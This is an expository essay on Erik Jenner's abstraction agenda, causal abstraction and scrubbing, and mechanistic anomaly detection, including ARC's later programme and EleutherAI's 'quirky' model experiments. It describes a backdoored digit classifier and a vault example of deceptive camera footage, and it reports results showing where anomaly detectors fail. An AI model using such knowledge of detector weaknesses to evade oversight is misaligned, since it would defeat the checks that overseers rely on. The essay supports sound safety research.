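Causal scrubbing unfolds the graph, so the time to compute a single scrubbed output can grow exponentially with the size of $H$. One interchange intervention takes only linear time, but there are exponentially many possible interventions, and Jenner and his co-authors weren't sure how much a small sample would miss. LCA also takes linear time once it has its maps, but learning them can require a prohibitive amount of computation. For example, if a node in $L$ holds an encrypted version of the input and the paired node in $H$ holds the input itself, $\tau$ has to break the encryption.

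A commenter who used causal scrubbing objected to parts of the comparison. The commenter said that causal scrubbing also specifies which interventions a test should use: those that preserve the distribution of inputs to each node of $H$. The commenter also saw the tree as a way to state more precise hypotheses, not to make the test stricter. For example, a researcher can claim that one component matters only through its effect on a particular later component. Finally, the commenter said that the method didn't depend on the restriction to swaps that leave $H$ unchanged, which lets the input-copying $H$ pass, though nobody had yet written up an extension.

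The biggest disagreement was about what counts as $L$. Users of causal scrubbing often rewrite the network before testing it, for instance by splitting a component's output into a simple function plus an error term. Jenner replied that if any rewrite with the same outputs is allowed, a hypothesis is no longer a precise claim about the original computation. The commenter agreed that some applications, including ELK, might require limits on rewriting. Jenner's concern is serious because his agenda is about mechanisms rather than outputs.

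In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested the method on artificial graphs whose correct explanation they knew. They found that the method identified true hypotheses and measured how wrong false ones were, but also that it had limitations.

Causal abstraction has since become a common language for interpretability research. The published version of Geiger and colleagues' paper uses it to describe causal scrubbing, circuit analysis, activation steering and several other methods. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared more than thirty measures of explanation quality on ten simulated systems, each with a correct explanation and deliberately broken alternatives. Only causal measures reliably distinguished the correct explanations from the broken ones, and only if they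 also intervened on the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. Such an intervention exposes the missing duplicate circuit in the example above. Méloux and colleagues constructed the maps between the two levels by hand, but researchers studying a trained network usually have to learn them.

### How powerful the maps may be

A network often spreads one concept over many neurons, so swapping individual neurons doesn't isolate it. Geiger's group therefore applies an invertible map $\phi$ to the activations, swaps some of the new coordinates, and applies the inverse of $\phi$ to return to ordinary activations. Their method, distributed alignment search, trains $\phi$ to make the network's outputs match those of $H$. Researchers normally restrict $\phi$ to rotations because they assume that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space.

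Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The theorem makes four further assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer retains all the information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
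- The network has room for every step of the algorithm in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.

The proof constructs $\phi$ layer by layer. Since the activations determine the input, $\phi$ can compute the value of any step of the algorithm and store it in a separate coordinate. The spare coordinates record earlier steps. After a swap, the inverse of $\phi$ can map the result to activations that make the network produce the same output as the algorithm. The map thus computes the algorithm itself, just as Jenner's trivial abstraction performed the rest of the computation.

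Such maps might exist without anyone being able to find them, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn them. They trained a small three-layer network on the equality task from the start of this section, with vectors in place of shapes. When $\phi$ was a rotation, IIA for the $H$ with two verdicts dropped substantially in the third layer, which suggests the verdicts are easier to find in earlier layers. With a non-linear $\phi$, the drop disappeared. On a network with random weights, which can't do the task, the most complex map reached an IIA above 80%.

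They found the same problem in Pythia, a family of language models, on the indirect object task. Here $H$ has one inner node, which records the order of the two names. Of the models they tested, only those with 160 and 410 million parameters learn the task. Yet non-linear maps achieved perfect IIA on untrained models of every size, down to 31 million parameters. The problem therefore extends beyond the theorem, which only covers networks that solve the task. Rotations came close to perfect IIA only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

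However, for an algorithm that first copies one of the four vectors, IIA on the equality task stayed around 50% with every kind of map, apparently because the non-linear map was too small. The map learned for Pythia also stopped working when the test sentences used names that were absent from the training sentences. Testing on new names is therefore one way to distinguish a map that captures a mechanism from one that has memorised its training examples.

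In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem and reply by appealing to generalisation. They hold that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, because the map gives real control over the network's behaviour, but that few of these matches explain anything. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing the two verdicts, we can predict that she will also solve it with arrows. A contrived map supports no such prediction, because it doesn't specify how the system would process arrows. The criterion is sensible, but it makes the quality of an explanation depend on inputs that nobody has tested yet.

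Restricting the maps to linear ones does not solve the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a linear map can combine two unrelated directions into one feature. Suppose one neuron is $-2$ for male subjects and $2$ for female ones but affects nothing. A second neuron makes the next verb plural if it is positive and singular if it is negative. "The man" gives $(-2, -1)$ and "the woman" gives $(2, -1)$, both with singular verbs. If we treat the average of the two neurons as a single feature and copy it from the run on "the woman" into the run on "the man", the average rises from $-1.5$ to $0.5$. This adds 2 to both neurons and gives $(0, 1)$, so the verb becomes plural, as if the network used gender to choose it.

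The same thing happened with a more plausible explanation. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, and a natural hypothesis is that it has a variable for carrying the one. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. By swapping one coordinate, they could remove the carry, so that the model answered 81 instead of 91 for 27 + 64. But when they deleted both coordinates, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't rely on these coordinates to add, because networks can sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

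LCA has the same weakness, and the argument is shorter because its maps don't have to be invertible. If every paired node in $L$ retains the whole input, $\tau$ can recover the input from the activations, run $H$ on it, and return the value of the corresponding node in $H$. Every local check on ordinary runs then succeeds for any $H$ with the right outputs. LCA rejected the invented even-or-odd node above only because the inner node of $L$ was always 0. If that node had held a copy of the input, $\tau$ could have computed whether the input was even.

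LCA can make this harder by taking each parent's activations from a different input. The map can't alter the output node, so the network's actual output on the mixed activations has to match $H$'s output. Jenner's requirement that the map be simple also helps, since it rules out maps that run $H$ themselves. But a simple map can still read information that the network never uses. In the gender example, a linear map can read the subject's gender off a neuron that affects nothing, and on ordinary runs LCA would accept a gender node in $H$ as long as $H$'s output didn't depend on it.

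## Anomaly detection, heuristic arguments and the fate of the agenda

Jenner's main attempt to apply abstractions was in mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). A MAD task consists of a function, usually a neural network, a set of trusted inputs and a set of untrusted inputs. By assumption, the network behaves normally on the trusted inputs. The untrusted inputs may be normal or anomalous, and a detector has to tell which are which without any labelled anomalies to learn from. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* points out that with labels, this would be an ordinary supervised learning problem.

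The difficulty of anomaly detection depends on what the trusted inputs cover. If people can verify any single input with enough effort, they can collect trusted inputs of almost every kind, and the detector can simply flag whatever is unfamiliar. If some inputs are too complex for anyone to check, the trusted ones are all easy, and the detector has to generalise from them to the hard ones. Jenner thought that this would take something more, possibly interpretability.

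### An abstraction as a detector

To build a detector, one could fit an abstraction to the network on trusted inputs and then flag any input on which the consistency condition fails. With a locally consistent abstraction, we can compare the value of each abstract node with the value that the abstraction predicts from the node's parents. One way to score an input is to add up the discrepancies:

$$s(x) = \sum_X \big\| f_X(\tau(a_{\text{pa}(X)})) - \tau(a_X) \big\|^2$$

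Here $a_X$ stands for the network's activations on input $x$ at the node paired with $X$, and $a_{\text{pa}(X)}$ for the activations paired with the parents of $X$. The score is close to zero on trusted inputs because we chose $\tau$ and $f_X$ to make it so. A high score means the abstraction doesn't account for what the network did.

Suppose the network in the vault example first works out three facts about the future:

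- $D$ is 1 if the diamond is in the vault.
- $S$ is 1 if someone has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.
- $L$ is 1 if the lights are dim.

The network then predicts that the footage will show a diamond ($I = 1$) if $D$ or $S$ is 1. The trusted inputs include cases with and without the diamond, but never a picture or dim lights. On these inputs $I$ always equals $D$, so an abstraction can keep only $D$ and $I$, with the rule $I = D$. If a thief takes the diamond and puts up a picture, the network has $D = 0$, $S = 1$ and $I = 1$. The rule gives $I = 0$, so the detector flags the input. Nobody needs to know what $D$ stands for, which is why MAD might be easier than interpretability.

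A much simpler method would also catch the thief. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the activations on trusted inputs and measures the Mahalanobis distance of a new input's activations from the mean, which accounts for their usual spread and correlations. Since $S$ was 0 on every trusted input, $S = 1$ stands out. But $L = 1$ also stands out, even though dim lights are harmless. The abstraction ignores $L$, so it gives fewer false alarms in this example.

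However, the trusted inputs don't determine which abstraction we get. Another abstraction extracts "$D$ or $S$" from the network's state and predicts $I$ from that. It fits the trusted inputs equally well, but it also fits the theft, so it never flags the theft as an anomaly. The trivial abstraction in Jenner's framework had a similar defect.

*Concrete empirical research projects* suggests flagging a new input if a search finds any explanation that works on the trusted inputs but fails on the new one. This would catch the thief, since the rule $I = D$ fails. But "$L$ is always 0" also works on the trusted inputs and fails when the lights are dim, so the false alarms return unless researchers have some principle for restricting which explanations they search over.

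Researchers could also use causal scrubbing to detect anomalies. They would look for a circuit that preserves the network's performance under scrubbing on trusted inputs, then flag inputs on which scrubbing reduces performance much more. Jenner expected that choosing which circuits to search over, and doing the search, would both be difficult in practice.

### ARC's rival notion of a reason

ARC hoped to use heuristic arguments to define the "reason" for an output. Filan (2023) interviewed Mark Xu, who developed the approach with Christiano, about the paper behind this hope, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. The paper poses the problem of making heuristic mathematical reasoning precise, and a solution might lead to a mathematical definition of a mechanistic anomaly.

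Take two bits, $A$ and $B$, each of which is 1 half the time. How often are both 1? The general formula is

$$P(A = 1 \text{ and } B = 1) = P(A = 1)\,P(B = 1) + \operatorname{Cov}(A, B)$$

where the covariance measures how far the bits vary together. If we know nothing about the covariance, we presume that the bits are independent, set it to 0 and estimate 1/4. If we then learn that the bits are always equal, the covariance is 1/4 and the estimate rises to 1/2. If we learn instead that they are always opposite, the estimate falls to 0. Revisions like these are what separate a heuristic argument from a proof.

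To see how this could give a notion of "reason", suppose the vault has two cameras and each shows the diamond half the time. If we presume the cameras are independent, we would expect both to show it a quarter of the time. In fact both show it half the time, and the explanation is that they film the same diamond. On a new input where both cameras show the diamond, we would check whether the same explanation applies. It wouldn't apply if someone had tampered with both cameras.

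A heuristic argument estimates a quantity, often an average over many inputs, and can combine many small considerations, whereas an abstraction is a simpler computation that has to stay consistent with the original on each input.

Jenner suggested that abstractions of computations might be linked to heuristic arguments through the correspondence between programs and proofs in logic. In this correspondence, a program's type matches the statement proved. For example, a program that takes a pair and returns its first member corresponds to a proof that "$P$ and $Q$" implies $P$. An abstraction of a program might then correspond to a proof with some of the detail missing, and such a proof might be a heuristic argument.

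There is reason to doubt this. A neural network's type is only "takes a list of numbers and returns a list of numbers", and the statement corresponding to that type is trivial. An abstraction of the network would therefore only sketch a proof of that statement. An argument about the network's behaviour would have to start from a proof about the network, and the agenda has no method for turning abstractions into such proofs.

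By April 2024, Jenner and his collaborators thought that abstractions were ultimately less general than heuristic arguments. They still considered abstractions a reasonable candidate for defining mechanisms, and said there were already tractable ways to use them for mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) at scale.

### ARC's programme in 2026

ARC has since moved its effort away from anomalies. In 2025 it adopted a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. The paper starts from a simple safety scheme in which developers build a classifier for catastrophic outputs, search for inputs that produce such outputs, and train the model to stop producing them. Random sampling usually misses rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically on one input in a billion, a million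 random inputs will contain no failure 99.9% of the time.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate the failure rate from the network's weights instead. It calls such an estimate "mechanistic", but has no exact definition of the word. The rough idea is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour seen so far. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) illustrates this with the whole numbers up to $2^{30}$, each of which scores $+1$ if it has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ otherwise. Suppose we check 1,000 of them and their scores add up to 40. Sampling gives an estimated average of 40/1,000, or 0.04. For the mechanistic estimate, we presume that the unchecked scores average zero and are unrelated to the checked ones, which gives $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004.

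This estimate could be badly wrong if the presumption is false. ARC holds that there would then be some structural reason for the failure, such as the equality of the two bits in the earlier example, and that someone could supply this reason as advice to correct the estimate.

The clearest success so far concerns MLPs (plain layered networks) with random weights. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, reports a method that estimates such a network's average output without running it. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and works out the distribution's cumulants (the mean, the variance and further statistics of the same kind) after each layer in turn. For wide networks, it is more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in practice. Because these networks are untrained, Hilton compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction,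 and expects the inductive step, which concerns training, to be much more difficult. *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and turning it into advice.

MAD is now an optional part of ARC's plan and "mostly on the back burner". *A Mike's-Eye View*, which does not represent the views of the whole organisation, says that its author can't explain how MAD would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. It adds that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC had publicised doubts about its approach before, in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (Hilton, 2025), which recommended three critical posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher. One of those posts is about MAD.

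Paul Christiano has returned to ARC as executive director. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, so a search like the one that trains networks could also explain them. He gives the second bet less than even odds, and puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He still believes that explanations would help developers reward a model for the right causes of a good result, which was the purpose of MAD. But ARC has done little on this recently, because he expects the bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

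### The turn to experiments

Soon after he published the agenda, Jenner began *cupbearer*, a software library for MAD named after the servant who tasted a king's wine for poison. It lets researchers write a new task or detector and compare it with existing ones. According to the code index ecosyste.ms, the project was created in March 2023 and its latest recorded change was in January 2025.

The worked example on PyPI's *cupbearer* page, which documents an early version, trains a small network to recognise handwritten digits. The training data contain a backdoor meant to make the network answer "zero" for any digit if the top left pixel is white. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, trained only on clean images, then has to pick out the images with the white pixel.

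This example uses a simple baseline and no abstraction. Jenner evidently tried abstractions as well, since he later regretted not worrying more when his idea failed to beat simple baselines. But he doesn't seem to have published any results for an abstraction-based detector, so we can't tell how far behind the baselines it was or on which tasks.

In April 2024 he published an introduction to MAD and, with Rehnberg and Daniels, the list of research projects. They argued that researchers could make progress without a definition of "mechanism" by building harder and harder benchmarks. Detection also gives interpretability tools a test that doesn't depend on human judgement. For instance, a sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can measure whether these features help a detector much more easily than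 they can measure how well people understand them. However, tasks with known answers may all be poor substitutes for realistic cases. Two years later, the three researchers' series, *Empirical mechanistic anomaly detection*, still contained only these two posts.

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, ran the most extensive tests. It trained "quirky" models, which answer correctly if the prompt mentions Alice and use a faulty rule of thumb if it mentions Bob. The detector has to flag when the model is using Bob's rule. In the first round, described in EleutherAI's *mad research update*, the group trained Mistral 7B on twelve sets of questions, including one in a version Jenner supplied. The code was a branch of cupbearer. The group's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that no mechanistic method consistently beat baselines that use only activations.

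In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made the test harder by replacing Alice and Bob with sixteen names each, because a detector could succeed on the original data just by noticing the name. The trusted inputs were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test inputs were hard questions with twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names. Detection became worse or stayed the same on all but one task.

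They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous input gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the average scores on some of the tasks:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 |
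| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Some of the low scores had causes other than weak detectors. Llama never learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the hemisphere, implication and science questions, so there was nothing to detect. On the population and science questions, the easy and hard sets also had very different proportions of "true" and "false" answers, which the researchers hadn't intended. The detectors failed most clearly on sentiment, where the models did learn Bob's behaviour but the detectors mostly missed it.

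Detectors that used more of the network's structure gained little. Some estimated how much overwriting the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between words, would change the answer. When detectors learned only from trusted inputs, the best of these averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.73 on Llama, while the best detector based on activations alone averaged 0.85 and 0.76. An activation-based detector that could also use the unlabelled test inputs reached 0.94 and 0.79.

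One result is more encouraging for MAD. The detectors did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer as on questions where their answers differ, so they must have detected something other than the answer. It could have been the faulty rule of thumb, or only the model's internal record of which kind of person the prompt mentions.

None of the detectors that Johnston and colleagues describe used an abstraction in Jenner's sense. The method that overwrites attention heads comes closest, since it relies on interventions, but it has no high-level model and no consistency condition. The experiments therefore don't refute abstraction-based detection, but they show that the simple baselines are strong and that using information about how the network computes is not enough to beat them.

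### Jenner's judgement and later work

About a year and a half into his PhD, Jenner wrote that he had become less excited about theoretical work, especially his own, though he remained excited about ARC. He thought such work was useful less often than he had expected, and that he had been wrong to consider himself a poor fit for experiments.

On 1 January 2025, Jenner published a list of his research mistakes from the previous two years. The first was staying too attached to an idea he liked, using abstractions of computations for mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). He wrote that "there could be something there", but that he had wasted a lot of time on it. He said he should have paid more attention to simpler baselines, including versions of his own method with parts removed, as several researchers he respected had told him.

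He also regretted doing purely theoretical work without collaborators or good mentorship, and with only about two and a half years of research experience. He thought such work needs strong collaborators, good feedback from experiments, or a lot of experience. He regretted spending too long on the Cupbearer library, which had drawn him towards experiments that were easy to run with it. He had also looked into related work too late several times.

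These are mostly criticisms of how he worked. The failure to beat baselines is evidence against the idea itself, but only against its use in detection. A definition of abstraction could be correct and still give a worse detector than the Mahalanobis distance, if the anomalies in the available tasks happen to produce unusual activations. Jenner's reasons for seeking a definition also didn't depend on MAD. He argued that deciding what counts as a good explanation may be hard to automate, whereas searching for explanations that meet a given definition is not. If so, people should work on the definition first and let AI systems do much of the searching.

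Christiano's plans for ARC rest on a similar division. He reports that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work, but thinks that their conceptual research may remain "slop". Improvements in AI systems have made the argument stronger, but they have also made a good definition more important, because a powerful search will find whatever satisfies the criterion, including maps like those that gave untrained networks a perfect interchange score.

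Jenner himself moved on to other research. In June 2024 he posted evidence that a chess-playing network had learned to look ahead, a more concrete version of the tree-search example he had used in 2022. He joined Google DeepMind's AGI Safety & Alignment team in February 2025, according to the *Erik Jenner* page of MATS, a mentoring programme in which he has supervised researchers. He has since worked on monitoring the written reasoning of AI models and, more broadly, on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if they try to. He had included not working on control sooner in his list of mistakes.

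Nobody appears to have taken up the agenda under its own name. Research on causal abstraction continues, but it began independently of Jenner. Another researcher's *MAD Agenda* proposes mathematical conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress on MAD, and invites collaborators to work on them.
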